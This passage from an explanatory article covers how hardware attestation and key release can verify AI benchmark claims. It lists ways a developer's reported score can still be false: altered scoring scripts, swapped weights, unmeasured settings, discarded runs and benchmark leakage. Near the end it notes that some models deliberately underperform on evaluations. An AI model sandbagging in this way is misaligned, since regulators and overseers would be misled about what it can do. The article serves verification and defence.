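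The digest identifies an image file, but the CPU's report contains a launch measurement, so someone still has to work out which measurement the registered file should produce. Changing the kernel, the drivers, the model server or a relevant setting alters the measurements, and the owner has to approve the new ones before the broker releases production keys again. If E were part of such an image, correcting a typo in its scoring script would lock the weights until the owner approved the new measurements.

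Key release protects M well from the server's operator, but it helps the outsider much less. In NVIDIA's design, the model's owner controls the policy for the model key. In this example the owner is the developer, who can approve any image and already has an unencrypted copy of the weights to run elsewhere. NVIDIA also makes the owner responsible for securing the image, so the developer, who is the party under suspicion, would decide whether anyone can log in.

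The broker's records could show that W received the key at a certain time. They would not contain Q, C or S, so the outsider would still need the signed digest.

The author of Q can also encrypt the questions and release the key only to a VM running W. The developer then cannot read the questions beforehand or give them to M in a different program.

### Three runs that pass every GPU check

In each of these cases, the developer's claim about the evaluation is false, even though the eight H100s are genuine, have current firmware, and produce reports that match NVIDIA's manifests.

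Schnabl and colleagues gave a compressed Llama model 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model scored 51.4%, or 257 correct answers. Leaving out the answers that their program could not read raised the score to 57.4%, which implies there were about 52 of them. A developer could announce the first scoring rule, run a script that applies the second, and gain six points without changing the model's answers.

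Changing the script would not affect the GPU reports, but it would alter a CPU measurement, so the outsider would reject the quote at step 2.

This protection applies only if the grading happens inside the VM. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's own staff evaluated the outputs. That is reasonable when the evaluator is independent, but the hardware evidence can't cover grading that people do afterwards. If the developer grades the answers outside the VM, the outsider should insist on the transcript.

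**Different weights.** The developer tests a larger or more precise model and calls it M. The same Llama model scored 58.9% in its original 16-bit form on an ordinary GPU and 51.4% in compressed 4-bit form, though the two setups also differed in context length. A developer who sells the compressed version could publish the original's score.

W and E are unmodified here, so the CPU measurements are correct as well. The only sign of the switch is that h_M in the quote differs from the hash in the manifest. A design that measured the program but not the weights would not detect the switch.

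Even the right h_M is not enough if W can contact other machines. E could load the approved weights, hash them and then send the questions to a stronger model over the network. Reviewers should confirm that W blocks outgoing connections during the test.

**An approved program can load unmeasured settings.** According to Trail of Bits, this happened in Meta's system before launch. The VM loaded configuration files after the measurement, and those files contained environment variables, which are named values that Linux passes to programs. A malicious insider could have used one of them, LD_PRELOAD, to load their own library, and that code would have run inside the VM while attestation still passed. Meta fixed the problem by restricting the characters in these variables and checking for dangerous ones such as LD_PRELOAD.

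A developer could do something simpler with E. Suppose E reads the number of attempts from an environment variable, and the developer changes it from 1 to 5. If M has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt, and E accepts one correct attempt, the expected score becomes

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%.

Real attempts are less independent than this, so the gain would usually be smaller. The outsider would still see an approved image, the right weights and the right questions. W can prevent this by hashing all the settings into h_C and ignoring settings from any other source.

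The audit also found that the ACPI tables, which describe the VM's hardware to its operating system, were unmeasured. A malicious host could have used them to define fake devices with access to the VM's memory. On TDX, RTMR0 usually covers these tables, so the outsider should have an expected value for that register too.

The evidence in the three cases looks like this:

| Case | GPU reports | CPU measurements | Report data |
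|---|---|---|---|
| Different scoring script | Pass | Do not match | Unreliable, because unapproved software wrote it |
| Different weights | Pass | Match | h_M does not match the manifest |
| Unmeasured settings | Pass | Match | Matches, unless W includes the settings in h_C |

### Discarded runs

A quote that passes every check proves that one run took place, but the developer may have run E twenty times and kept the best result. The nonce n doesn't prevent this, because the developer can boot W repeatedly with the same n and send only one of the quotes.

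Selection can make a large difference. Suppose E has N = 200 questions and M has a p = 60% chance of getting each one right. The best of k independent runs will score about

p + c_k √(p(1 − p)/N),

where c_k is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. The square root is 3.5 percentage points. For ten runs c_k is 1.54, so the best score is about 65%. For 27 runs it is about 2.0, giving 67%.

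Real runs can also differ by several percentage points. Schnabl and colleagues ran their compressed model on three CPU setups and got 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. They attribute the differences to random sampling.

Developers can choose which models to report, as well as which runs. Trask and colleagues cite research by Singh and others showing that one leading AI lab tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, then published the top scorer. *MemStrata* (2026), which reports scores on tests of language models' long-term memory, warns that hashes and signatures do not stop someone from selecting favourable results outside the test program. It recommends that anyone reporting a result also publish all failures and a complete record of requests and responses.

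An outsider who has only published scores can still ask how much selection would explain them. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) tests whether a published lead is statistically compatible with no real difference between providers, under a stated assumption about hidden selection. If it is, the paper calls the lead "not margin-certified", which does not mean that the provider tested anything in secret.

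The author of Q can also use key release to count the runs. Each time W boots, it creates a new key pair and puts the public key in a first quote. The author uses that public key to encrypt the key for Q, so that only that VM can read it, and adds an entry to a public log. W runs the test once and then shuts down. If the log shows three releases and the developer reports one score, the outsider can ask about the other two releases.

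This works only while the questions are secret. If Q is public, the developer could test fifty variants on ordinary machines without attestation, then use W for the winner, and the log would show only one run.

### Whether M is the deployed model

h_M identifies the weights that took the test, but customers may be using different ones. The developer might have updated the model since, or might run a compressed version to save money.

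Schnabl and colleagues extend their protocol to the machine that serves customers, which also runs in a TEE. It downloads the attestation from the audit, hashes the weights it receives and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the attestation. It then signs each answer together with the customer's prompt, the model's hash and the audit score, so a customer can check that the answer came from the audited model.

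Their protocol also handles compressed models by having a TEE do the compression and sign the hashes of both versions. This proves that one model came from the other but not that they behave alike, and the gap between 51.4% and 58.9% suggests that they may not.

Meta's system has part of what a deployed service would need. The company records a hash of each model in a log run by Cloudflare, and other machines can check that a model is in the log before they accept it. If an evaluation of the same file had produced the same hash, an outsider could connect the evaluation to the deployed model. However, Meta keeps the weights private, so outside researchers can't compute the hash themselves.

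Meta logs its system prompts separately from its models. Changing the prompt could make the model refuse fewer dangerous requests without changing the model's digest. The outsider should therefore compare the deployed settings with C as well as the weights with h_M. If the developer offers M only through an online service without attestation, customers have to trust the developer about both the settings and the weights.

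### Whether E is a good test

M's training data may have included the questions. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. They also cite 2026 work showing that leaks inflate scores more when more data leaks and when the model is larger. h_M fixes the weights but contains no information about the training data, so the Gemini pilot used AILuminate prompts that no model had processed.

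The opposite problem can occur in a test for dangerous abilities, where a low score favors the developer. Schnabl and colleagues note that some models intentionally underperform during evaluations. If M did this, W would accurately record the weak answers, and the outsider would receive a valid quote for a score that understates what M can do.

E might also measure the wrong thing. Even if a multiple-choice chemistry test ran exactly as published, on the right weights and with no discarded runs, it could give a regulator very little evidence about whether M can help someone make a chemical weapon.
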